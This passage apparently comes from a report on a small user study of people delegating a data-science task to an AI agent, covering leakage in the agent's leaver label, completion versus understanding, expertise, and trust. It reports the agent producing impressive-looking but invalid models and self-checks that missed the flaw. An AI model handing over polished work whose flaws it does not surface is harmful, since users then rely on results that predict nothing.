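The data did not record who had left, as noted in the instructions, so participants had to find a reasonable substitute. This was a trap because, without guidance, the agent tended to build the substitute from the same information it then used for its predictions. For example, it might count anyone whose number of meetings had fallen sharply as a leaver, and then "predict" leavers from that same fall. The model would look very accurate without having predicted anything about who leaves.

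Fifteen participants produced a model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of those 11 people noticed. It was hard to see because the notebooks looked finished and the accuracy scores looked impressive. Some participants asked the agent to check its own work. Two of them ended up with complete notebooks, but the agent's check did not reveal the flaw to either.

Participants who understood their work better had completed less of it. The researchers asked them how their model worked and what was missing from the data. The seven who gave the best answers had completed an average of 30% of the required work, compared with 76% for the other eleven whose understanding the researchers could score. One designer sent the agent only two prompts and finished everything, but could not explain how the model worked. Another spent the session asking questions and finished nothing.

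The time limit probably made this trade-off worse. The company had originally used the task to assess job applicants, who got several days for it. With more time, the careful participants might have finished, and the others might have gone back to study what the agent had done, though there would have been a lot to study. One participant said that when an agent writes a lot of code at once, the code becomes difficult to understand, let alone correct.

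Expertise helped only when people used it. Participants with more data-science experience scored 51% on understanding, compared with 22% for the rest. Yet three of the eight experts scored zero. One of these three divided the work among several AI agents, did not look at their intermediate steps, and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

People who had said beforehand that they trusted AI and were comfortable delegating to it were more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with using AI, but their notebooks were not significantly more complete or valid. What people did during the session mattered more. Those who kept more of the decisions for themselves understood the work better (0.73) but finished less of it (−0.59). These figures are rough because the study had only 20 people. They also don't show that staying involved caused the better understanding,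 since experts were more likely both to stay involved and to understand the work.

Less experienced participants also overestimated how much control they would keep. Before the task, all 20 participants rated how involved they usually were when working with AI, from 1 (the agent works alone) to 5 (the person is fully involved). The researchers then rated their actual involvement in the task on the same scale. The 12 less experienced participants rated themselves about one point too high on average. Seven of them overestimated their involvement and none underestimated it. The experts' ratings were about right on average. Only four participants changed their rating after the task. However, participants were rating their usual work, and they may stay more involved in tasks they know well.
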